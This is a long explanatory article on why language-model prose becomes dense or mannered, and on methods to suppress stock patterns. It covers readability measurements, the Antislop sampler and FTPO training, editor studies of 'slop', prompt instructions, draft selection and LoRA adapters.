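The table of differences no longer lists writing density for Fable 5.2, but it does list "final reports". Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section called "Make reports easy to follow" for developers whose users read reports after long tasks, so the company still expects some difficulty in the situation it described for Fable 5. Anthropic also tells developers that the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks, barely changes the length of its replies, so they have to control length and tone through the prompt.

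### Counting constructions that slow readers down

The most detailed measurements come from Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*. They counted constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slower or harder reading:

| Construction | Example from a model | Why it can be hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare word sequences | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | Readers slow down at words they can't predict |
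| Long dependencies | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | Readers have to remember "guitar" until they reach its verb, "teaches" |
| Object relative clauses without "that" | "the job you hate" | The word order is less usual, and no word marks the start of the clause |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | Readers have to work out which nouns belong together |
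| Verbs made from nouns | "calendar it" | Readers may first take the word as a noun |
| Verbs that normally need a living subject, used without one | "A song doesn't ask you to turn melancholy into a calendar item" | Readers use the subject to predict what kind of verb will follow |

The last row comes closest to what Anthropic calls mannered prose. The others mostly concern density.

Nine of the models were at or near the frontier: four Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5), three GPT-5.6 models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models from the Llama and Olmo families. The texts came from three settings. In chat, 12 models each held ten conversations with a simulated user, on topics such as learning the guitar at 40. In coding, the nine larger models each looked for bugs in five real programs and answered questions about their work. All 14 models also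 wrote essays for seven school assignments.

Longer sentences allow longer dependencies, so the researchers compared sentences of similar length and excluded any over 30 words. The comparison shows whether a model arranges its sentences awkwardly for their length, but it doesn't test the complaint that the sentences are too long.

### Comparisons with people and with paraphrases

Clark and colleagues took their human baselines from film and television subtitles for chat, Stack Exchange for coding, and 2,934 highly rated essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. All nine larger models used rare word sequences more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one. In chat, most of them also put more distance between grammatically linked words, stacked more nouns together, and used more object relative clauses without "that".

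The two results that hold for all nine models come only from the essays, because the study has no human figures for those measures in chat or coding. Professional adults might also use rarer word sequences than 15-year-olds do, so age may explain part of the gap. The chat baseline, film dialogue, is not a close match either. Film characters rarely discuss subjects such as mortgages, so written advice about buying a home should contain more stacked nouns than their dialogue, whether a person or a model writes it.

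The second comparison doesn't require human-written text. The researchers had a program translate each of the models' sentences into Japanese and back into English, which roughly preserves the meaning but changes the wording. If a construction becomes rarer after the round trip, the model used it even though another wording was available.

In all three settings, nearly all the larger models' original texts had more rare word sequences than the translated versions. The same was largely true of verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects, and object relative clauses without "that". Object relative clauses with "that" were less common in the originals than in the translations, so the models seem more likely to leave out "that" when it is optional. The effects were smaller in the essays, where translation significantly changed the number of stacked nouns for only two models.

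This comparison has its own bias, because machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, whoever wrote the original. The small models partly control for this, because translation changed text from the Llama models and the Olmo base model only a little. But their wording may already have been so common that translation had little to replace. Translating the student essays the same way would show how much good human writing changes.

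Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons (seven measures in each of the three settings). In eight of these, the margins of error didn't overlap. The study included only ten chats and five coding sessions per model, but Graphite also scored Opus 5.5's articles as less mannered than Opus 5's. The study didn't include Fable 5.1 or 5.2, so it can't test Anthropic's statement about Fable 5.2.

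The study did not test readers. It shows that models use constructions that people found hard to read in other experiments, but not that people misunderstand these answers or take longer to read them. Some of the counted examples look harmless, such as "the job you hate" and "mirrors", counted as a verb made from a noun, in "This process mirrors real-world challenges". A direct test would give people either a model's original answer or a plainer paraphrase, time their reading, and ask them questions about the content.

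### What a length penalty does to grammar

Clark and colleagues suggest that density comes from training on mathematics, code and reasoning. Such training rewards a model for the right answer whether or not a person could follow its wording. If the training also penalizes long outputs, it pushes the model to use fewer words.

To test whether this could happen, they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. The reward for a sentence $y$ written from a description $x$ was

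$$R(x,y) = c(x,y)\,f(y) - \lambda |y|$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the sentence describes the event correctly and 0 otherwise, $f$ is 1 if it has the right format and 0 otherwise, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. Many events had two correct sentences that differed by one token, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong".

As in the earlier formula for preference optimisation, a second penalty of size $\beta$ can keep the model close to its starting point. If the short version saves $\Delta$ tokens, the best solution multiplies its odds against the long version by $e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value in the experiment, and a saving of one token, a sentence pair that starts at 50% each would change as follows:

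| Penalty per token ($\lambda$) | Odds multiplied by | Share of the short version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 56% |
| 0.03 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 12.2 | 92% |

Without the second penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the trained models leave out "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions they were trained on. People vary more, and they tend to keep "that" when the following words are hard to predict, which helps the listener.

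The models also left out "that" in two constructions that were not part of the training, such as "was sure (that) the door was locked". But the preference for short forms hardly spread beyond "that". Only one of four unrelated choices shifted. The models came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house", but only without the second penalty. The experiment therefore shows that a length penalty can remove optional words, but not that it produces stacked nouns, invented labels or arrow chains.

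It is also very different from a commercial model's training. The outputs were single sentences, so leaving out one word noticeably changed the reward. In a coding task that runs to thousands of tokens, a length penalty would mainly reward a model for skipping whole steps, and these much larger differences could hide the effect of leaving out one "that".

### Whether long technical tasks explain the style

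The evidence fits fairly well for density. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presents Fable 5.1 as an advance in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. Anthropic also warned that Fable 5 was hard to follow after long stretches of such work. During a task, a model may invent a label for something it mentions often, then use the label in its report to a user who has never seen it. This can happen within one conversation, even if training never favoured dense prose.

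In the Olmo models, the difference between original and translated text grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model, and again to Olmo Think, which was trained to reason before answering. Although Olmo Think is small, its differences were as large as those of the frontier models. This is the study's best evidence that reasoning training matters, but the two tuned versions went through different post-training, so the comparison can't show which part of that training was responsible.

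Opus 5.5 also works as a coding agent, but its prose is less dense than Opus 5's in almost every comparison. If technical training does cause dense prose, developers can evidently reduce the effect without giving up that training.

The length explanation works less well for mannered prose. "A dial worth turning" has as many words as "a parameter worth varying", and "this point earns its keep" is one word longer than its plain version, so a penalty on length wouldn't favor either mannered phrase. Some figurative verbs save words, and Clark and colleagues note that "bites" can replace "causes an issue". But Graphite found mannered prose in ordinary web articles written from a single prompt, where the model had no long task to report on. The habit could still have spread there from technical work, much as mentions of goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

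Other explanations are guesses of varying plausibility. A post on slhck.info assumes that reinforcement learning is responsible and compares the result to a model's private reasoning spilling into its answer. Deng observes that Claude can draw on precise terms from many technical communities, more than any one person could know. On that view, each term may be clear to some specialist, but the mixture makes the prose hard to read.

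OpenAI has come closer to naming a cause, though for a different model. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that someone at a developer town hall in January 2026 asked Altman about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy". "I think we just screwed that up," he replied, according to Futurism's *Regression to Mean*. He said OpenAI had decided to put most of its effort into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering, and he hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5.

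Altman described neglect, saying that OpenAI had limited resources and put few of them into writing. Clark and colleagues propose that training on code damaged the model's prose, which Altman did not claim. If neglect is the cause, more work on writing should fix the prose with no change to the technical training. If technical rewards favour dense prose, that style should return each time a developer extends the technical training, unless another reward counteracts it.

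A developer could tell the two explanations apart by saving checkpoints throughout a long period of technical training and having each one explain the same topics to a general reader. The prose should stay about equally dense if neglect is the only cause, and get steadily denser if the other explanation is right.

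## Antislop: banning phrases during generation and training them out

A developer can suppress a stock pattern without knowing what caused it. The most complete published method is *Antislop*, by the independent researcher Samuel Paech and three colleagues. Their software lists the words and phrases a particular model overuses and blocks them while the model writes. It then uses the blocked attempts as training data, so that the model avoids those phrases even without the blocking. The researchers tested it on fiction, mainly with Google's Gemma 3 12B, and also trained Mistral Small 3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B.

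### Building a list for one model

The software has the model answer 2,000 creative-writing prompts from Reddit. It counts single words, and it also counts two- and three-word phrases after dropping function words such as "a" and "her". For example, "Her voice was barely above a whisper" counts towards "voice barely whisper". It then compares these counts with the human baseline. In Gemma's stories, "heart hammered ribs" had an overuse ratio of 1,192.

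Under the published settings, a list of 2,000 patterns contains 1,000 words, 500 two-word phrases and 500 three-word phrases. Of these, 480 never occur in the human text.

A developer has to write search patterns for sentence structures because the software doesn't discover them itself. The researchers published five search patterns for the "not X, but Y" family.

Many models overuse the same words and phrases. The researchers compared 67 models and found "flickered" among the 120 most overused words for nearly all of them. "Voice barely whisper" was among the 40 most overused three-word phrases for 69% of the models.

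Using general text as the baseline for single words also affected which words the lists share. "Muttered", "nodded" and "whispered", which are ordinary in fiction, are on more than two thirds of the lists. "Containment" and "addendum" are on about three quarters, probably because of what the prompts asked for.

### Going back to the start of a phrase

A sampler is the part of the software that picks each token from the probabilities a model computes. An ordinary sampler never revises its choices, but the Antislop sampler can go back. Suppose that "voice barely whisper" is on the list and a story has reached "Mara leaned closer, her". The probabilities here are invented:

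1. The sampler picks "voice", which has a probability of 60%. The main alternatives are "eyes" at 20% and "hands" at 10%.
2. The model continues with "barely above a whisper". The sampler checks the text against the list after every token, and now finds a match.
3. It deletes everything from "voice" onwards.
4. It lowers the probability of "voice" at that position.
5. It picks again, this time "eyes", and the model continues with "on the door".

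The fourth step uses the formula

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

where $s$ is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. At $s = 0.4$, the probability of "voice" falls by a factor of 10,000, from 60% to 0.006%. The sampler also drops any token that is much less probable than the best remaining one. If the cutoff is a tenth, "voice" is out, and "eyes" is twice as likely as "hands". The model can still write "her voice cracked", because the sampler acts only when a whole listed phrase has appeared.

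A weaker ban lets a listed word through when there is no good alternative. In the paper's example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model has written "The art of". "Tapestry" has a probability of 99%, and the next candidate, "Mural", has 0.05%. At $s = 0.2$, "Tapestry" falls to 0.99%, which is still about 20 times as probable as "Mural", so the sampler accepts it. The sampler then ignores that occurrence to prevent an endless loop.

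The researchers also asked for stories that used a listed phrase exactly three times. At $s = 0.4$, the sampler removed about 90% of listed patterns from ordinary stories but still allowed requested phrases.

### Why a ban on single tokens fails

A simpler method is to ban the first token of each listed item everywhere. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", this also bans every other word that starts with the token "cat". Banning phrases made of ordinary words does more damage. Banning "voice barely above a whisper" would remove "voice" from every story, and a list of thousands of phrases would remove much of the basic vocabulary.

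In the tests on Gemma, an LLM judge gave the untreated stories 67.8 out of 100 for writing quality. Using single-token bans for 8,000 patterns lowered the score to 28 and made the stories repetitive, misspelt and incoherent. The Antislop sampler, set to a full ban, removed every listed pattern without lowering the score.

The sampler is slow because it may have to go back hundreds of times in one answer. It cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, so the same text would take about 3 or 25 times as long. The researchers describe these as worst cases, since few users would need such long lists. The sampler also needs the model's token probabilities, which chat app users don't have.

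### Turning bans into training data

*Final Token Preference Optimization* (FTPO) avoids the delay by training the model itself. Each time the sampler goes back, it records a training example. In the paper's illustration, a story has reached "Once upon a time, Princess", and the model was about to write "Elara". The example has three parts:

- the prompt and the story so far
- the rejected token, "Elara"
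- several chosen tokens that the model also considered plausible, such as "Nadia" and "Freya"

No person or LLM judge has to compare answers, because the list decides which token to reject.

FTPO works with *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to all possible tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Training minimises the sum of three penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_T\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \lambda_N\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}}$$

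The constants $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_N$ set the weights of the last two penalties. The preference penalty pushes the chosen tokens above the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} w_c \log\left(1 + e^{\,m-\Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_{c \in C} w_c}, \qquad \Delta_c = y_c - y_r$$

Here $C$ is the set of chosen tokens, $y_c$ is the logit of a chosen token $c$, and $y_r$ is the logit of the rejected token $r$. The gap $\Delta_c$ is the chosen token's lead, and $m$ is the lead that training aims for. The weight $w_c$ is $(m-\Delta_c)/m$, limited to between 0 and 1.

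Suppose $m$ is 2, the default, and "Elara" has a logit of 5 while "Nadia" has 3. "Nadia" trails by 2, so its weight is 1 and its penalty is $\log(1+e^4)$, or about 4. Once "Nadia" leads by 2, it is about seven times as probable as "Elara" and its weight is 0, so training stops pushing it further.

The other two penalties keep the model close to its original state:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\left(|y_j - y_j^{\text{ref}}| - \tau,\, 0\right)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} \left(y_j - y_j^{\text{ref}}\right)^2$$

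$T$ contains the rejected and chosen tokens, $N$ contains all other tokens, and $|T|$ and $|N|$ are their sizes. The original model's logit for token $j$ is $y_j^{\text{ref}}$. Logits for tokens in $T$ can move by up to $\tau$ from their original values without a penalty, while any change to the logits for tokens in $N$ is penalized. The published settings are $\tau = 0.5$, $\lambda_T = 0.05$ and $\lambda_N = 0.4$.

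FTPO uses logits because probabilities have to add up to 1. When "Elara" becomes less probable, other tokens become more probable even if their logits stay the same. A penalty on probabilities would counteract those increases and disturb unrelated tokens.

DPO can learn from the same examples, but with only one chosen token in each. For a pair of single tokens, its loss simplifies to

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_c^{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

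where $\Delta_c^{\text{ref}}$ is the chosen token's lead in the original model. This loss has no term for any other token and no point at which the push stops. With $\beta = 0.1$, the push is still more than half its original strength after the gap has grown by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

The researchers changed FTPO's limits to test their effects. When they raised $m$ to 16, Gemma's writing score fell from 67.9 to 19.6, and its text collapsed into repetitions of single words. With $\lambda_T$ set to 0, the score was 39.7. Raising $\lambda_T$ to 0.4 kept the writing intact, but listed patterns fell by only 56% instead of 85%.

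### Results for three models

The table gives the main results. GPT-5 scored the short stories and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the long ones. Word variety is relative to the untreated model. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Model and training | Listed patterns removed | Short stories | Long stories | Word variety | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
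| Gemma, untreated | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| Gemma, FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
| Gemma, FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
| Gemma, DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemma, DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 57.1% | 86.4% |
| Mistral, untreated | – | 72.9 | 56.0 | 100 | 81.2% | 90.0% |
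| Mistral, FTPO, 1,000 patterns | 89% | 74.6 | 58.4 | 102 | 81.1% | 89.5% |
| Llama, untreated | – | 64.3 | 36.8 | 100 | 80.1% | 92.9% |
| Llama, FTPO, 1,000 patterns | 66% | 63.2 | 35.6 | 100 | 79.9% | 92.3% |

FTPO removed most of the listed patterns with little harm to the writing. The 90% reduction reported in the abstract doesn't hold for Llama, which degraded so easily that the researchers trained only its last layer. Gemma lost three points on MMLU when trained on the 2,000-pattern list but none when trained on the 8,000-pattern list. A longer list should not do less harm, so some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs.

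The table exaggerates DPO's weakness because it uses $\beta = 0.1$. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns and $\beta = 1$, DPO removed 75% of the patterns and lowered quality by less than 1%. FTPO still removed more of them (94%).

The quality scores mainly measure whether training damaged the text. GPT-5 scored the stories on spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. No human readers compared stories written before and after training, so nobody knows whether readers would prefer the later ones.

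### Frequent phrases that a text needs

A ban based on frequency also blocks useful phrases, such as "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" in an answer to a user who has just replaced the processor.

Weaker bans don't solve this, because they rely on the model's own probabilities. "Tapestry" is very probable in an essay on tapestries because the word is necessary there, but "Elara" may be just as probable after "Princess" because the model habitually uses it. The sampler treats both words the same way, so a weak ban is most likely to let through the model's strongest habits.

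Banning contrasts could also introduce errors. The published search patterns start at the negative word, so if a model wrote "The bottleneck is not the CPU but disk I/O", the sampler would go back to "not" and make it less probable. The model might then continue "The bottleneck is" with "disk I/O", but it might also write "the CPU" and reverse the meaning. The researchers used these patterns to remove every contrast they counted in the output of a small model, Qwen3 4B, but did not check factual answers. The patterns also miss "Y rather than X", which a model could use instead.

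### New patterns in place of the old ones

The removal rates in the table cover only listed patterns, so they don't measure whether new ones have replaced them. The researchers also compiled a new list of overused items for the trained Gemma model and compared it with lists for other models and for human writers. The trained model's list was closer to the human writers' lists than any other model's was, which is some evidence against full replacement.

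The software can run extra rounds to catch newly overused items. But the published settings for the 2,000-pattern list allow no additions after the first round, so the test of that list did not use this feature.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports an independent test of a larger Gemma model trained with FTPO, in which the listed names became rarer and other names became more common. Training also halved the concentration of English sentence openings but left the dominant Spanish opening unchanged. When a prompt banned the trained model's 20 most frequent names, "Fitzwilliam" became its most frequent name, with 51 uses.

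The study also measured this replacement across 19 models, with the bans written into the prompt. Two randomly chosen characters from the same model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time without a ban and 1.6% with one. Matches between familiar names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, but matches between new names rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%, which offset about a sixth of that drop.

They were also less natural. The share of characters in English stories whose first name appears in official records fell from 52% to 20%. FTPO might do better, because its replacements are tokens to which the model already assigned a reasonable probability in that sentence.

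In the study's own remedy, the model writes a story with placeholders for the names and suggests five sets of names. A program keeps a running count of the names used and avoids those that have already appeared often. This cut the rate of shared names to 0.4%, but used 3.3 times the usual number of tokens. Most of the improvement came from the placeholders and the five suggestions, which cut the rate by 89% without the count. Names are an easy case because a program can replace one without rewriting the sentence.

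### Use since publication

The researchers presented *Antislop* at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026, but the sampler is older than the paper. KoboldCpp, a program for running language models on one's own computer, added it in October 2024 with a limit of 48 phrases. The program shows text after a short delay, in case it has to go back and replace a banned phrase. A 2026 version still includes the sampler, which doesn't work with a new mode that handles several requests at once.

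Paech also adapted FTPO to keep small models from repeating a passage such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until they run out of space. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published in July 2026, reports that training against the first token of each loop cut the share of answers with loops from 10.2% to 1.4% in one of the company's models, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5 4B.

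This shows that FTPO is useful beyond fiction, but it isn't an independent replication, because Paech wrote the report. Liquid AI also found that one round could expose other tokens that start loops, so a second round sometimes helped. Training for too long often created new loops.

Other researchers have adopted Paech's measurements. *Output-Space Search* (2026) uses a "Slop-Score" that gives 60% of its weight to listed words, 25% to the "not X, but Y" pattern and 15% to listed three-word phrases. Because the lists are fixed, a model can improve its score by switching to phrases that aren't on them.

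OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have said whether they use Antislop or anything similar.

### What editors mean by slop

Antislop treats slop as a matter of frequency, but readers use the word for other faults too. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people who work in fields such as writing, linguistics and language technology to define it. They sorted the answers into seven categories under three themes:

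| Theme | Categories |
| --- | --- |
| Usefulness of the information | density, relevance |
| Quality of the information | factual accuracy, bias |
| Style | structure (repetition and formulas), coherence, tone |

Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries. They judged whether each text as a whole was slop and marked the passages at fault. On the 55 texts that all three read, they hardly agreed on which were slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 between pairs of editors. A measure less affected by how rarely they chose "slop" ranged from 0.07 to 0.21.

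The editors agreed more about which passages were flawed. Between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor marked overlapped with another's. Some of this overlap is chance, because one editor marked more than three times as many passages per article as another.

Stock patterns fall mainly under structure, which had the lowest agreement of any category, at 0.15 on the second measure. Factual accuracy had the highest, at 0.75. Shaib and colleagues report 0.51 for structure in news articles alone, which is hard to reconcile with the overall 0.15 because 45 of the 55 texts were news.

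In the news articles, problems with relevance, density, tone, coherence and bias predicted whether an editor would call a text slop, but problems with structure did not. An editor might therefore still call an irrelevant article slop even with every listed phrase removed.

Automatic measures did little better than guessing. The best one used only grammatical features, such as the depth of sentence structures. Given one text that an editor had called slop and one that an editor had not, it would pick out the slop 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

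GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini also had kappas close to 0 when compared with the editors. The models labelled 3% to 8% of the texts as slop, while the editors labelled about a third. The editors agreed no better with one another, so the low kappas don't show that the models are worse judges than people. But they are a reason for caution about *Antislop*'s writing scores, which also come from GPT-5. GPT-5 can probably recognise misspelt or incoherent stories, but may not detect whether a story has become less formulaic.

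*SlopBench* (2026) concludes from the editors' disagreement that slop may not be a single quantity, and counts only a small set of surface signs. It also finds that every model's text was more varied than the human text it was compared with. A high word-variety score in *Antislop* therefore doesn't mean a text is free of stock patterns, though the scores are useful for detecting damage from training.

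## Instructions, adapters and rewriting: experiments in turning a pattern down

People who use ChatGPT or Claude can't apply the Antislop methods themselves. Boggia tested five other ways to reduce one pattern, contrast by negation, in Italian text. Three need no training: instructing the model, choosing among several drafts, and rewriting the text afterward. The other two train an adapter, a small detachable set of added weights.

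A program counted how often the pattern appeared per 10,000 words. The rate was about 14 in human speeches and about 12 in human argumentative prose, although the second figure comes from a single eighteenth-century author, Cesare Beccaria. Boggia aimed to match these rates because some contrasts are useful. None of the experiments measured the quality of the texts or whether they kept their meaning. Boggia only looked through the trained adapter's outputs and found them coherent.

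### One line in the prompt

Three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) each wrote on four topics in three genres. They wrote every text twice, once from a neutral prompt and once with an added line requesting affirmative phrasing and naming the forms to avoid. This produced 72 texts, 12 per genre in each condition.

| Genre | Neutral prompt | With the instruction | Reduction | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
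| Speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% | 0.03 |
| Argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% | 0.004 |
| Promotional text | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% | 0.43 |

The reduction in promotional text could easily be chance. In the other two genres, Boggia concludes that the instruction brought the models back to roughly the human rate, but that is true only of the average, and no single model was close to it. Sonnet and Opus stopped using the pattern, while Haiku's rate fell by about half. If the three models wrote equal amounts of text, Haiku still used the pattern about 33 times per 10,000 words in speeches and 52 times in essays.

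The instruction also named almost the same forms that the program counted, so the count would have missed a switch to "Y rather than X".

A specific instruction seems to work better than a general one. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, an instruction to avoid clichéd names slightly increased repetition in 13 of 20 models, while a list of 20 forbidden names reduced it overall. But the list backfired with Llama 3.3 70B, which otherwise rarely names its characters. When given the list, it began naming characters and called 78 of them "Zorvath".

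Instructions are also least reliable against strong habits. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. For example, it had to name the capital of France without writing "Paris". The model broke the rule in 5% of its answers when it would otherwise have given the forbidden word less than 20% of the time, and in 44% when it would have given the word at least 80% of the time. In 27% of the failures, the instruction had made the word more likely.

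A ban on a sentence structure should be easier to obey, because a writer can nearly always make the point another way. Even so, Rana's results are a reason to describe the wanted wording instead of only naming the unwanted wording. Anthropic's instruction against mannered prose does this by giving literal replacements.

The effect may also weaken as a conversation goes on. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that a forbidden concept tended to return right after the instruction, and returned more strongly when a longer or related passage followed the instruction.

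### Choosing among drafts and rewriting them

In another experiment, Boggia generated six drafts for each of six prompts and kept each prompt's draft with the fewest contrasts. The overall rate fell by about two thirds, from 59.9 to 20.9. The rate in speeches fell to zero, but the rates in promotional text and essays stayed near 30.

This is about what ordinary variation between drafts would produce. Suppose a model's 400-word texts contain 2.4 contrasts on average, or 60 per 10,000 words, and the number varies at random from draft to draft (a Poisson distribution). The draft with the fewest contrasts out of six would then contain 0.7 on average, or 17 per 10,000 words. More drafts would lower the rate further, but each takes as much computation as the first.

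In the rewriting pass, a model recast a finished draft in affirmative sentences. This removed every contrast that the program could count, including any that the text needed.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, provide the quality check that these two experiments lack. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to find and replace clichés and other faults, using AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had corrected. The models rewrote each of 100 drafts 20 times, and a reward model trained on the same corrections scored the results. Nine professional writers then ranked three versions of each text from best (1) to worst (3):

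| Version | Average rank |
| --- | --- |
| First draft | 2.26 |
| A randomly chosen rewrite | 2.09 |
| The rewrite with the highest score | 1.58 |

A single rewrite was only slightly better than the draft, and most of the improvement came from selecting among many rewrites. The random rewrites also had an advantage, because the researchers had discarded any that scored below the draft.

Choosing between drafts depends on a good judge. On a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons, the specialised reward model agreed with the human judgement 74% of the time. GPT-4o, given no examples, agreed 41% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Picking the draft with the fewest contrasts would also work poorly, because a dull or inaccurate draft with none would beat a good one that contained a single "not X but Y".

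Rewriting can also leave patterns in place or lose content. *Small Is Enough* (2026) tested models of several sizes on passages full of stock phrases such as "furthermore" and "in essence". The smallest model changed "utilized" to "used" in one passage but kept "furthermore" and "in essence", and it lost some of the content of another passage. The largest removed stacked phrases most consistently, but a model with 1.5 billion parameters left fewer stock phrases than one with 3 billion.

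### How an adapter works

A language model represents text as lists of numbers. At each layer it multiplies such a list, $x$, by large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds a correction built from two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$:

$$y = Wx + s\,BAx$$

$A$ reduces the input to a few numbers, each measuring one feature of it, and $B$ turns those numbers into an adjustment to the output. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The number of features is the *rank*, and $s$ is the adapter's strength. Setting $s = 0$ restores the original model, and setting $s = 0.5$ halves every adjustment.

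If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, $A$ and $B$ together contain about 262,000, or one sixty-fourth as many. According to *LoRA* (2021), the method can cut the number of trained parameters for GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000. It also adds no delay when the model runs, because a developer can add $sBA$ to $W$ beforehand.

Boggia trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the open model that Rana studied, on a single graphics processor. The finished file is about 250 megabytes.

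### Training on pairs and training on plain answers

The training data consisted of pairs of texts with nearly the same meaning, one with the contrast and one without. For example, "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change" became "I work as a consultant, with a focus on organisational change".

Boggia first trained an adapter with DPO on 570 such pairs. The adapter learned to rank the training pairs correctly, but the rate of contrasts on new prompts rose from 60.3 to 68.9.

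One possible reason is that DPO rewards making one answer more likely relative to another, even if both become less likely. Suppose a plain answer and its contrastive version each start with a probability of 2%, and training cuts the plain answer to 1% and the contrastive one to 0.2%. The training loss has improved because the plain answer is now five times as likely as the contrastive one. But 2.8 percentage points of probability have moved to other answers, which may also contain contrasts.

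*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls such a fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that the lost probability can shift to answers the model was already likely to give. In an experiment with a small Qwen model, DPO lowered the probability of the rejected answers but raised that of the model's most likely answer, which was not among the preferred ones. A stock pattern is by definition something the model is likely to produce. Boggia did not track these probabilities, so this explanation is untested for the adapter.

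The rise may also be due to chance. The untreated Qwen model had a rate of 75.4 in one of Boggia's later tests and 61.4 in another, which used different prompts. That difference is larger than the rise after DPO.

The second adapter used supervised fine-tuning on only the plain answers from 797 pairs. This method directly raises the probability of plain wording, and it cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7. The two attempts also differed in the number of pairs and in rank (16 for DPO, 32 for fine-tuning), so the training method may not explain the whole difference in results. DPO did reduce stock patterns under different conditions in the Antislop experiments.

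### Finding the human rate

A rate of 1.7 is far below the human one, so Boggia tried the fine-tuned adapter at five strengths. Each genre had two prompts with six texts per prompt:

| Strength | Speeches | Promotional text | Argument | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (off) | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 | 61.4 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 | 55.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 23.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 | 6.7 |
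| 1 (full) | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| Human rate | about 14 | unknown | about 12 | – |

The overall rate falls steadily, but no single strength suits every genre. At a strength of 0.75, argument matches the human rate but speeches have no contrasts. Speeches would match the human rate at about 0.4, but argument would then still have about three times the human rate. An operator would therefore need a separate setting for each genre and a way to recognise the genre of each request.

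In promotional text, the weakest setting raised the rate from 68.5 to 96.0. Boggia takes this as evidence that a partly applied adapter can make a genre worse before a stronger setting improves it. The increase could also be due to chance. If the texts averaged 350 words, the count rose from about 29 uses to 40, and random variation would produce a gap that large about one time in six. An operator would have to test each setting on many more than 12 texts to tell which explanation is right.

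The human rate used as the target is also uncertain, because the Italian program makes far more false matches in human text than in model text. If the error rates from Boggia's check apply here, about two of Beccaria's 12 matches are real contrasts, compared with about ten of the adapter's 12.3. The setting that appears to match the human rate would then produce about five times too many contrasts.

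A model could use contrasts at the right rate and still keep the empty ones while dropping those that correct a reader's mistake.

### Correcting the reward model

An adapter changes a finished assistant, whereas *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) deals with an earlier stage, the reward model. The paper studies five possible biases in that model, towards long answers, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vague claims.

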